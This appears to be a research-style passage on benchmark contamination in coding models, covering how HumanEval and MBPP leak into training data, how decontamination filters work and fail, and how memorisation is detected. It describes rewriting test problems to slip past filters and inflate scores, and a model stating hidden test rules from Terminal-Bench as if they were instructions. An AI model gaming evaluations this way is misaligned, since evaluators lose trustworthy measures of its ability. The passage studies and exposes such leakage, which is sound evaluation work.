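Codex, GPT-4 and phi-1 failed to solve between 33% and 54% of the Python problems in these three studies, so it was reasonable to ask whether they could program at all without relying on memory. For the leading models of 2026, that question can be answered using tests by METR, an organisation that gives AI systems software tasks and records how long the same tasks take human experts. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete successfully half the time.

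Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that looked much too low. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long and the model could already do most of the shorter ones. Even the bottom of the interval is more than half a working day, whereas many HumanEval functions would take a programmer a few minutes. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' skills at AI research work were also getting harder to measure.

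*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans longer were generally harder for the systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a much bigger step in difficulty than going from 3 minutes to 30. A model that often succeeds at tasks of several hours is well beyond the level that HumanEval tests.

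So the ability is real, but that doesn't show that HumanEval scores measure it. A score is a valid measure of an ability if more capable models score higher because they are more capable. A thermometer stuck at 37 °C gives the right reading for a healthy patient even though it isn't measuring the patient's temperature.

Under the formula for memorised solutions, q + m(1 − q), models of different ability can get the same score. A model that can solve 95% of unfamiliar problems and has memorised nothing scores 95%, and so does one that can solve 80% and has memorised solutions to three quarters of the benchmark. Even with proof that the first model can do half a day's programming, their HumanEval scores would still not distinguish the two.

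Real ability limits how much memory can inflate a score, since a model that would solve 97% of unfamiliar short functions can gain at most 3 points. The strongest models are probably close to that level, but a time horizon of several hours doesn't guarantee it. METR tests models as agents, which can run their code, read the error messages and try again, while pass@1 allows a single attempt with no chance to test it. A model could excel as an agent and still make occasional mistakes on pass@1. The limit also applies only to models that have shown such ability on other tests. Another model with the same HumanEval score may have much more to gain from memory.

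## Searching the training data for benchmark problems

Some developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for HumanEval problems. A search needs a rule for what counts as a match. Strict rules find only copies, while loose ones also find reworded versions, along with many unrelated texts. Developers also use these rules to remove test material before training, which is called decontamination, so the rules matter even for models whose training data is secret.

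### Matching words and characters

The simplest method is to look for an n-gram, a run of n words, that appears in both texts. Some developers count tokens instead, the words and word fragments that a model reads. A typical threshold is 10 or 13 shared words in a row. Other versions use percentages. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, for GPT-2, OpenAI measured the percentage of a test's eight-word runs that also appeared in the training data. Common phrases scattered through a text can raise this percentage, so a later method counts only the longest matching run.

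An n-gram search reliably finds exact copies, but it misses copies in which a word has been changed every so often. It also flags unrelated problems that share stock phrases. When Gunasekar and colleagues searched phi-1's exercises for 13-word runs from HumanEval, one of their four false matches came from a sentence explaining what the frequency of an integer is. The HumanEval problem is to find the largest integer that appears in a list at least as often as its own value, while the exercise is to compute the sum of the squared frequencies.

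Substring matching compares characters instead of words. OpenAI used it to check GPT-4, looking for shared 50-character pieces. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched far larger collections of text for problems from 24 benchmarks. They used a compressed index that keeps search time from growing with the size of the collection. They cut each problem into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and called the problem "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the collection. Only 1 to 3% of the dirty problems were false alarms. However, the search requires an exact match, including capitalization, so it can miss a copy with small edits.

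Xu and colleagues found almost no trace of HumanEval. None of its 164 problems was dirty in the Pile, which ends in 2020, before HumanEval existed. None was dirty in a set of web pages running to 2022 or in a web crawl from January 2025, and one was dirty in the next crawl. Yet every HumanEval prompt appears at least 43 times on GitHub. The difference probably arises because the later collections consist of ordinary web pages, whereas people keep copies of HumanEval in code repositories. A clean result for web pages is therefore weak evidence that training data that also includes GitHub code is clean.

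A search based on edit distance can find copies with small changes. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, and dividing it by the texts' length gives a similarity score. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, slid a window the length of each reference solution through the training code and scored every position. A near-copy of one solution scored 91 out of 100 even though it was commented out, which means Python would ignore it. Renaming lowers the score more, and a copy of another solution with new names scored 79. The researchers judged that matches below about 72 were no longer relevant.

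### Comparing structure and meaning

Renaming a variable doesn't change a program's syntax tree, so Riddell and colleagues also compared trees, using Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses. The renamed copy that scored 79 on edit distance scored 93 on structure, but the commented-out program scored 0 because comments are not part of the tree. They therefore kept the higher of the two scores. They estimated that a full search of just the Python files in one large code collection would take about 520,000 hours of processor time, so they compared trees only for the 500 programs closest to each solution by edit distance.

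False alarms typically involve two unrelated tasks that need the same kind of loop. Gunasekar and colleagues, for example, found a 90% match between HumanEval's task of listing all the prefixes of a string and an exercise that increases each number in a list by how many numbers follow it. Both programs go through a sequence and add one item at a time to a new list.

Embedding search measures how closely the embeddings of two texts point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The right threshold for counting two texts as a match depends on the embedding model. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used 0.9 for one model and 0.6 for another in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. The right threshold also depends on the subject. On multiple-choice exam questions, a threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions,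 while 0.4 matched many unrelated algebra questions.

In their "LLM decontaminator", Yang and colleagues therefore use embeddings only to shortlist the training texts closest to each benchmark problem. GPT-4 then checks whether any of these texts is a reworded version of the problem. This check has no numerical threshold, so the result depends on the instructions GPT-4 is given. GPT-4 can give a wrong verdict, and the method misses any duplicate that the embedding search left off the shortlist.

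### One function, six checks

Here is a simple function in the style of HumanEval:

```python
def count_above(numbers, limit):
    """Return how many of the numbers in the list
    are greater than the given limit."""
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

And here is the same function with new names and a reworded description:

```python
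def tally_high(values, cutoff):
    """Given a list of values and a cutoff, count
    the values that exceed the cutoff."""
    hits = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > cutoff:
            hits += 1
    return hits
```

The two descriptions have 15 words each and never share two words in a row. The two functions share at most three in a row, such as "= 0 for", and only if symbols count as words. With spaces and symbols removed, the longest shared string is seven characters. Leaving out the descriptions, it takes about 46 character edits to turn one function into the other. The longer one has 130 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 46/130, or about 65%, even though the syntax trees are identical.

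Someone could also replace the whole loop with one line, `return sum(v > cutoff for v in values)`, which gives the same answers but has a different tree.

| Method | Typical rule for a match | Renamed and reworded copy | One-line version |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 10 or 13 words in a row | missed | missed |
| Substring | 50 characters in a row | missed | missed |
| Edit distance | 80% similar or more | missed | missed |
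| Program structure | 80 to 95% of the tree | caught | missed |
| Embedding search | depends on the model | probably caught | probably caught |
| Embeddings and a judge | judge says it is the same task | probably caught | probably caught |

Nobody can compute an embedding by hand, so the last two rows are predictions based on the tests that Yang and colleagues ran on rewritten HumanEval problems.

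### Rephrased HumanEval problems

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could benefit from training on test problems that the usual filters miss. They had a language model rewrite HumanEval and told it to copy no more than three words in a row, rename every variable, make up new worked examples and, where possible, use a different algorithm. It could also insert pointless commands to break up matching text. If an automatic check still recognised the result, the model tried again.

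Yang and colleagues then trained CodeLlama on the rewritten problems and solutions. On the original HumanEval, the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 32.9% to 67.7%. Both reached 100% when they were trained on the original problems instead.

This experiment is close to a worst case, because its training set consisted of rewritten versions of the test problems. In ordinary training, such texts are scattered among billions of others. The experiment still shows that removing every n-gram match can leave enough rewritten problems in the data to more than double a score.

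Yang and colleagues also translated the solutions into C. Training on these translations raised the larger model's Python score to 48.2%, a gain about a quarter as large as that from rewritten Python. Training on translations into five languages raised the score to 67.1%. Knowledge of a solution can therefore carry over between languages, but only partly if the model has seen it in just one other language. This modestly supports treating Codex's similar Python and JavaScript scores as evidence against heavy memorisation, although C is less like Python than JavaScript is.

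To compare detection methods, they assembled 100 pairs that each contained a HumanEval problem and its rewritten version, plus 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of duplicates it finds with the share of the pairs it flags that are duplicates. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.5. The table gives the results for the 10-word rule, the better of the two embedding models and the GPT-4 judge.

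| Method | Original problems | Rewritten in Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word n-gram | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings and a judge | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The n-gram scores of zero are not very informative, because the rewriting procedure was designed to evade such checks. The judge's near-perfect scores probably overstate how well it would do in a real search. Random pairs are easy to tell apart, but a real search gives the judge the most similar texts out of millions, and many of those resemble a benchmark problem without being the same problem.

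Yang and colleagues then ran the judge on public training data. They searched only a sample of each of the three largest collections, so the full collections may contain matches for more problems.

| Training data | Amount searched | HumanEval problems with a match |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack, a collection of open-source code | 4 GB | 31 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder-Data, the code behind StarCoder | 2.4 GB | 26 (15.9%) |
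| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 items | 26 (15.9%) |
| CodeAlpaca, written by an OpenAI model | 20,000 items | 21 (12.8%) |
| RedPajama, GitHub portion | 16 GB | 14 (8.5%) |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,000 items | 13 (7.9%) |
| Rosetta Code | 4,000 items | 4 (2.4%) |

Not all of these matches are clearly copied from HumanEval. The example that Yang and colleagues print from The Stack is a word-for-word copy of the "happy string" problem, including its solution. The one from StarCoder-Data is a HumanEval problem about cube numbers, rewritten as a debugging exercise with a remark added to one of the worked examples. A filter that looked for the complete description would miss it, but a 13-word rule would catch it. The CodeAlpaca example is a clumsily worded request to add up the numbers from 1 to n. This matches a HumanEval problem but is also a standard beginner's exercise, so its author could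 have written it without seeing the benchmark.

The counts also depend heavily on what the searcher accepts as a match. Matton and colleagues found very close matches for most HumanEval problems in a version of the evol-instruct data with 110,000 prompts. In a version with 78,000, a search that used GPT-4 to judge matches found them for only 13 problems. The extra prompts may explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

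### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

The largest search for reworded coding problems covers MBPP rather than HumanEval. Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). It has 974 tasks, 500 of them in the test set. Crowd workers with basic knowledge of Python wrote the tasks, each with a short description, a solution and three tests. The workers could consult the internet, so some tasks may already have been online. Some tasks were ambiguous or had odd inputs, and Austin and colleagues checked and edited 426 of the 974 tasks by hand.

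Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for MBPP in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They embedded a random 1% of its general training data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 GB in total. For each benchmark problem, they took the 100 closest texts from each of five datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to identify semantic duplicates among these texts, then Gemini 3 Pro to review the flagged pairs.

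Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, as did 75.9% of the problems in a second benchmark, drawn from the contest site Codeforces. Spiesberger and colleagues did not search for HumanEval problems, which they used only as a comparison test in a separate training experiment. HumanEval's simpler tasks resemble MBPP's, so many of them very likely have duplicates in the data too. Some of the 164 problems may not, because they have odd rules, like the one about happy strings.

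Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It did worse when the benchmark problem was only a special case or a component of the training text, missing 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for Codeforces. It also wrongly marked up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged and they searched only 1% of the general training data. But even a low false-positive rate matters when one match is enough to count a problem as duplicated. With 500 candidates per problem and a 5% error rate, a problem with no duplicates would get about 25 false matches in the first round. The second judge should remove many of these, but the measured error rates are for the first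 judge. The MBPP result is still fairly safe, because the closest match was already a duplicate for around 90% of the problems. That was true for only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, so the 75.9% result for Codeforces depends more on the long list of candidates.

Spiesberger and colleagues count as a duplicate any training text from which a model could learn to solve the test problem. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list, which is a different task that uses the same algorithm. Of the 1,200 MBPP matches they sorted by type, 42.9% were of this kind, and in another 22.6% the training text posed a more general problem. About 30% were copies, paraphrases or translations of the same task. The finding that every MBPP problem has a duplicate therefore does not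 mean that every problem has a reworded copy.

Even training code that performs the same task as a benchmark problem may just be ordinary programming. One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match is a short C function that gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1. Training on such code improves basic programming ability, which doesn't by itself inflate a score.

### How much the filters remove

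Spiesberger and colleagues also tested the matching rules from several model reports, and some standard methods, on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the share of duplicate pairs each would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule (13 shared words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
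| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Text fingerprints and 13 shared words | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone comparison | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, threshold 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates for either benchmark, and all the filters together removed 0.57% of the duplicates for MBPP. The Codeforces figures are higher mainly because 15.3% of its duplicates were nearly word-for-word copies, compared with 2.2% for MBPP.

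This test puts the filters at a disadvantage because Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data, removing any copies they found. On unfiltered data, the same rules would catch a larger share. The rules are also meant to find copies, and most of the MBPP matches pose a different problem. But the results show that a developer can apply all of these rules and still train on texts that teach the solution to nearly any MBPP problem. A filter strict enough to remove all those texts would also remove much of what a model needs to learn programming, so a sensible developer might not want it.

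### What "we decontaminated" establishes

When developers report that they decontaminated a model's training data, they usually mean that they removed texts sharing a long enough run of words or characters with certain benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the procedures described for nine models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method that the reports named matches text, with n-gram lengths ranging from 10 to 20. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a check on meaning, and it doesn't explain how the check works. Newer reports often omit the subject or refer readers to an older report.

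A developer's statement that it removed HumanEval problems from its training data is good evidence that the model did not train on exact copies, provided the developer names the matching rule and applied it to all the data. The statement provides very little evidence about whether the model trained on paraphrases, translations or exercises that another model derived from the benchmark, and none about whether the developer tuned the model to the benchmark.

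Even exact copies can survive if a filter skips part of the data or fails. Olmo 3's developers reported a score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its test problems in the data for the model's last training stage. The developers have since corrected the error. The Stack's creators had also filtered out HumanEval and MBPP by string matching, but Riddell and colleagues still found traces of both.

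In a report, "contamination" can also refer to the score rather than the training data. When OpenAI checked GPT-4, it flagged a quarter of HumanEval's problems and recalculated the score without them, which did not change what the model had learned.

A claim of decontamination is far more useful if the developer also reports the removal rule, the benchmarks and training stages it covered, and the number of texts removed. Outsiders can then at least work out which kinds of copies might remain in the training data.

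## Testing a model for recall when its training data is secret

Few developers let outsiders search their training data. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) checked the ten models at the top of one leaderboard and found that none of the developers had disclosed their training data. Without that data, outsiders can only test the model itself. They can measure how well it predicts the text of a benchmark problem, give it the beginning of a problem to complete, check whether its answers hardly vary, or let it keep generating after an answer to see whether it produces more of the benchmark.

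A model that is good at Python may give the same answer to a predictable problem every time, even if it was not trained on that problem. But without that training, it is much less likely to generate the problem's exact wording.

### Confidence in the test text

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next. If it gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

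perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that predicts every token perfectly has a perplexity of 1, and one that always assigns the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable under the model, so an unusually low perplexity may mean that the text was in the training data.

Many tokens in code are easy to predict even if a model has never seen the code, such as the colon at the end of a function's first line. The Min-K% test therefore averages the log probabilities of only the least likely k% of tokens, often with k = 20. Suppose a line has ten tokens, and a model that has never seen it gives eight of them a probability of 0.9. The other two, an odd function name and an arbitrary number, get 0.05 each. The perplexity is 2.0 and Min-K% is ln 0.05, or about −3.0. If training on the line raises the two hard tokens to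 0.5, perplexity falls to 1.25 and Min-K% rises to −0.7.

Low perplexity can also mean that a text is ordinary. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which presents a benchmark for writing software tests, reports that two code models had perplexities of 27 to 33 on Ruby code but only 3.5 to 6.1 on Go, Rust, PHP and Julia. The paper interprets all these values as signs that the models had not memorised the benchmark. If that is right, perplexity can differ more than fourfold between languages without any memorisation, and a low value for HumanEval may only show that a model was trained on a lot of Python.

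Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data and found that detection methods repeatedly failed. Perplexity and Min-K% often did little better than guessing on texts whose status was known, and one of the studies they cite found both ineffective for code generation. Some earlier successes may have come from comparing older Wikipedia text with articles about recent events, which are harder to predict because the events are new.

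Low perplexity on HumanEval suggests recall only if it is lower than the model's perplexity on similar text it hasn't seen. People usually copy HumanEval whole, so there is rarely an unleaked part to compare with, and newer problems may differ in style or difficulty.

### Completing a problem from its beginning

In a completion test, the model gets the start of a problem and has to supply the rest word for word. The "happy string" test by Matton and colleagues was a good one because the missing definition was arbitrary. More often, the rest is predictable from the start. Anyone who reads that a function should add one to every number in a list can predict that the example [1, 2, 3] will become [2, 3, 4].

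In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy and Karmakar took 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and blanked out either one long word in the question or one of the wrong answers. They asked six models to fill in the blanks, and counted a question as contaminated if the model restored the word or at least half of the wrong answer. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions.

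Reddy and Karmakar compare the word results with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which is right for guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. But a reader who knows some biology can fill in "The mitochondrion is the ___ of the cell" without having seen the question. Subject knowledge is harder to credit for restoring the exact text of a wrong answer, which the models did for only 14.2% of questions on average. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest share of flagged questions but never restored a word exactly, while the other five models did so at least half the time. That may have more to do with the form of DeepSeek-R1's answers than with its memory.

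In *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT snippets from collections of real bugs and counted type 1 clones, or copied stretches of code, between its completions and the originals. The evidence of copying was stronger for Defects4J, a popular Java collection from 2014, than for BugsInPy, a less popular Python one. This fits the idea that models memorise popular benchmarks, but Java programs also contain more standard phrasing than Python programs, which would produce matches even without memorisation.

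A model's failure to complete a test item is weak evidence that it never trained on that item. According to Fu and colleagues, word-for-word recall usually takes repeated exposure, and larger models and longer openings make it more likely. Completion and perplexity can also give opposite results. *CodeReviewQA* (2025) compares an older and a newer set of code reviews. The older set had far lower perplexity, which suggests more exposure, but models were less likely to reproduce its next five tokens exactly. The paper's explanation is that the older reviews resemble much of the models' training data, while the newer ones are less typical but probably came late in training, when models retain more exact wording.

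### Outputs that barely vary

*Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only a model's answers, so it works even when the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. For each problem, the model writes one answer with randomness switched off and 50 with it switched on. The tester cuts the answers to 100 tokens and measures the edit distance, in tokens, between the first answer and each of the other 50. An answer is "close" if the distance is at most 5% of the longest answer's length, which allows five edits in 100 tokens. A problem counts as leaked if more than 1% of the 50 answers are close, so one close answer is enough.

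The argument for recall is that separate answers rarely agree this closely by chance. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a second answer has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of repeating the same 100 tokens. But that chance depends heavily on the answer's length and the model's confidence. It rises to 36% for a 20-token answer, and to 37% for a 100-token answer with a probability of 0.99 per token. Many HumanEval functions are short, and a strong model may be almost certain how to write them.

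Dong and colleagues used a stricter rule for ChatGPT, flagging a problem only when more than 20% of the answers matched the fixed one exactly. This flagged 24% of HumanEval for an older version and 41% for a newer one. The shares fell to 10% and 11% after they rewrote the problems by changing the function signatures and examples and translating the descriptions into German, French and Chinese. The rule flagged none of 90 easy Codeforces problems published after the training cut-off.

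They call this strong evidence that ChatGPT had trained on HumanEval, but ChatGPT's success rate changed along with the share flagged. The two versions solved 61% and 72% of HumanEval, 43% and 47% of the rewritten problems, and 6% and 8% of the Codeforces problems. A model that knows how to solve a problem will probably answer more consistently than one that is guessing, so either contamination or skill could explain why the share flagged fell.

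The same objection applies to the corrected score that Dong and colleagues propose. They discard duplicate answers and any close to the fixed answer, then compute pass@1 from the rest. This lowered the newer ChatGPT's HumanEval score from 72.5% to 59.6%. In their simulations the correction hardly affected an uncontaminated model, but that model solved only 22% of the problems. A stronger model would repeat correct answers on easy problems, and the correction would discard them.

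### How often these detectors are right

A researcher can test a detector by deliberately adding benchmark problems to a model's training data. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, did this with small Pythia models, whose original training data, the Pile, predates HumanEval. Sela trained them on 100 HumanEval problems plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of another 32, and held back the remaining 32 for comparison. Each model went through this material three times. The table shows the percentage of problems that each method classified correctly for the largest model (410 million parameters). Guessing would get 50%.

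| Copies of each leaked problem | Share of parameters trained | Perplexity | Min-K% | Output variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 1 | all | 64 | 73 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 56 | 55 | 50 |
| 5 | all | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 67 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 | all | 100 | 100 | 72 |

Perplexity and Min-K% did very well when Sela trained all the parameters on five or more copies, but the output test stayed close to guessing until there were ten. Sela's explanation is that the output test detects only memorised answers, and a model can learn from a leaked problem without memorising one particular answer.

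Even these results are optimistic, because Sela chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the problems being classified, which requires knowing which ones leaked. The leaked problems also came at the end of training and made up a large part of it, whereas a real leak may be a few pages among billions.

Dong and colleagues found the opposite order. On their code problems, the output test was right 71.5% of the time, Min-K% 56.3% and perplexity 51.3%. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and so probably memorised more. Dong and colleagues also took the settings for the rival methods from earlier papers instead of fitting them to each case. The best detector therefore seems to depend on the model and the threshold, and an outsider has no good way to set the threshold when a model's training data is secret.

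Later training can also hide evidence that a model has seen a benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models that reason step by step before they answer. They trained a model on half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with worked answers, and then tested whether the detectors could distinguish those questions from the other half. Min-K% and two similar methods rated a leaked question as more suspicious than an unleaked one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

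Wang and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on questions from outside the benchmarks. The detectors got worse, but the benefit of the leak remained. The model averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, against 40.5% for one trained the same way without the leak. Reinforcement learning had made the model more confident in all its answers, which narrowed the gap in confidence between leaked and unleaked questions. When the leak came after the model had learned to reason, most detectors performed close to chance from the start, and the model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen.

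### Letting a base model write on

A base model has not learned to stop after an answer. If its prompt contains several solved problems and then an unsolved one, it will often solve that one and then write another problem in the same format. Evaluators normally cut off this extra text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models continue and checked whether the extra problems came from the benchmark.

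The models were ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from Baidu, MiMo-V2.5-Base from Xiaomi, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base from DeepSeek and Hy3-preview-Base from Tencent. The 20 benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning, maths, science and code. For HumanEval, each prompt contained three solved problems and one unsolved problem, and the model generated four continuations of up to 1,024 tokens.

A HumanEval problem counted as leaked only if a continuation contained its full signature and description, including the examples, and the full reference solution. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but a single renamed variable ruled out a match. Problems already in the prompt didn't count. The table gives the share that leaked for some of the benchmarks.

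| Benchmark | ERNIE | MiMo | DeepSeek | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| MBPP | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

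Chance is a poor explanation for the HumanEval matches. In one case, ERNIE received problem 66, which asks for the sum of the character codes of a string's capital letters. After solving it, ERNIE wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its reference solution. Problem 67 asks for the number of mangoes in a basket, given the total number of fruits and a string such as "5 apples and 6 oranges". The original misspells "for example" as "for examble", and both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced the typo.

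A model that had only learned to write similar exercises would be unlikely to produce the same basket, with the same numbers and the same spelling mistake. The order of the problems also suggests that the training data contained the whole benchmark in one file, like the many copies on GitHub.

This test can mislead on WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. The test counted 12.6 to 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked across the four models, but the researchers don't treat this as evidence of exposure. Apart from WinoGrande, HumanEval had the highest leakage of the 20 benchmarks in every model. That fits the argument that popular tests leak most, although HumanEval also had four continuations per problem, while most benchmarks had one. The title's claim that leakage is accelerating has less support, because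 the researchers tested no earlier versions of these base models.

### Marking leaked problems wrong

The researchers also recalculated every score with the leaked problems marked wrong, and called the result an Anti-Hack score. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems in the normal test, but it had recited 158 of them, so its Anti-Hack score was 6/164, or 3.66%.

| Model | HumanEval score | Problems leaked | Adjusted score |
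|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 100.00% | 158 | 3.66% |
| MiMo | 98.78% | 121 | 25.76% |
| Hy3 | 88.72% | 11 | 82.62% |
| DeepSeek | 76.37% | 15 | 67.84% |

The adjustment gives no credit for any problem that a model can recite, even though the model may also be able to solve it. ERNIE's adjusted score of 3.66% is therefore a minimum, and its score without exposure could lie almost anywhere between that and 100%. Even the minimum is reliable only if the test found every leaked problem, because a model may also have memorised some of the problems that still count.

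Across all 20 benchmarks, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first place to last. DeepSeek and Hy3 lose less than 1.5 points each, and MiMo loses 5. The new order depends partly on how much each model recited, so it shouldn't be read as a ranking by ability.

The HumanEval results are more informative for DeepSeek and Hy3, because most of the problems remain after excluding those each model recited. DeepSeek solved about 75% of the problems it did not recite, compared with 76% of all 164, and Hy3 solved about 89% of both. The recited problems therefore account for very little of either score. This comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's check on GPT-4, since the remaining problems may also have been in the training data.

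MiMo solved about 98% of the 43 problems it did not recite, which could reflect skill or exposure that the test missed. It led Hy3 by 10 points on HumanEval but by only 2 on MBPP, where neither model recited more than 0.4% of the problems. This is some evidence that exposure widened MiMo's lead on HumanEval, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### Why HumanEval+ seems almost clean

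HumanEval+ has the same problem descriptions as HumanEval, but only 2 to 8% of it leaked under the strict rule because Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions. A model that recites a problem with its original solution gets a match on HumanEval but usually not on HumanEval+. An appendix to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives the results when only the signature and description have to match.

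| Benchmark and rule | ERNIE | MiMo | DeepSeek | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, description and solution | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| HumanEval+, description and solution | 6.1% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval, description only | 98.2% | 78.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| HumanEval+, description only | 98.8% | 72.0% | 23.2% | 17.7% |

When the solution is ignored, the results for the two benchmarks look almost the same. The remaining differences probably come from random sampling, since each benchmark was run separately. The low strict figures are therefore no reason to treat HumanEval+ as a fresh test.

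The adjusted score also depends heavily on the choice of rule. ERNIE's HumanEval+ score falls from 84.76% to 78.66% if a match requires the new solution, but to 1.22% if the description is enough. Neither figure is a good estimate of its score on unfamiliar problems. The strict rule misses problems that ERNIE can recite with their old solutions. The loose rule also removes problems for which a model may have memorized only the description. DeepSeek, for instance, recited 36 HumanEval descriptions, but only 15 of them with the reference solution.

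### When a model recites nothing

None of the four models recited a complete MATH-500 problem with its answer, and DeepSeek and Hy3 recited no MBPP problem with its solution. When the rule didn't require the answer, three of the models recited between 0.8 and 2.0% of the MATH-500 questions. The researchers warn that a score of zero doesn't prove the problems were absent from the training data. A model may have seen a problem too rarely to reproduce it, or may need a different prompt to do so.

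Exact matching also misses exposure to reworded problems. For example, Yang and colleagues trained CodeLlama on rewritten problems, which did not train it to reproduce the original wording. A continuation test could easily classify such a model as uncontaminated.

The test also needs a base model, which the developers of closed models don't provide. A finished assistant has learned to stop once it has answered, so researchers have to look for recall elsewhere, for example in its written reasoning.

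The clearest recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while K3 never did. When a task file contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat check in which an automatic judge found hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 and 6 of 66. On a task to harmonise music in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked,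 although its instructions gave none. A musician could guess sensible ranges, and some of the judge's findings may be mistakes. Still, K3.1 Pro's further training probably included the tests or something derived from them, because guessing doesn't easily explain why it stated hidden rules so much more often than K3, or why it kept to rules that the task contradicted.

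## How much exposure raises a score

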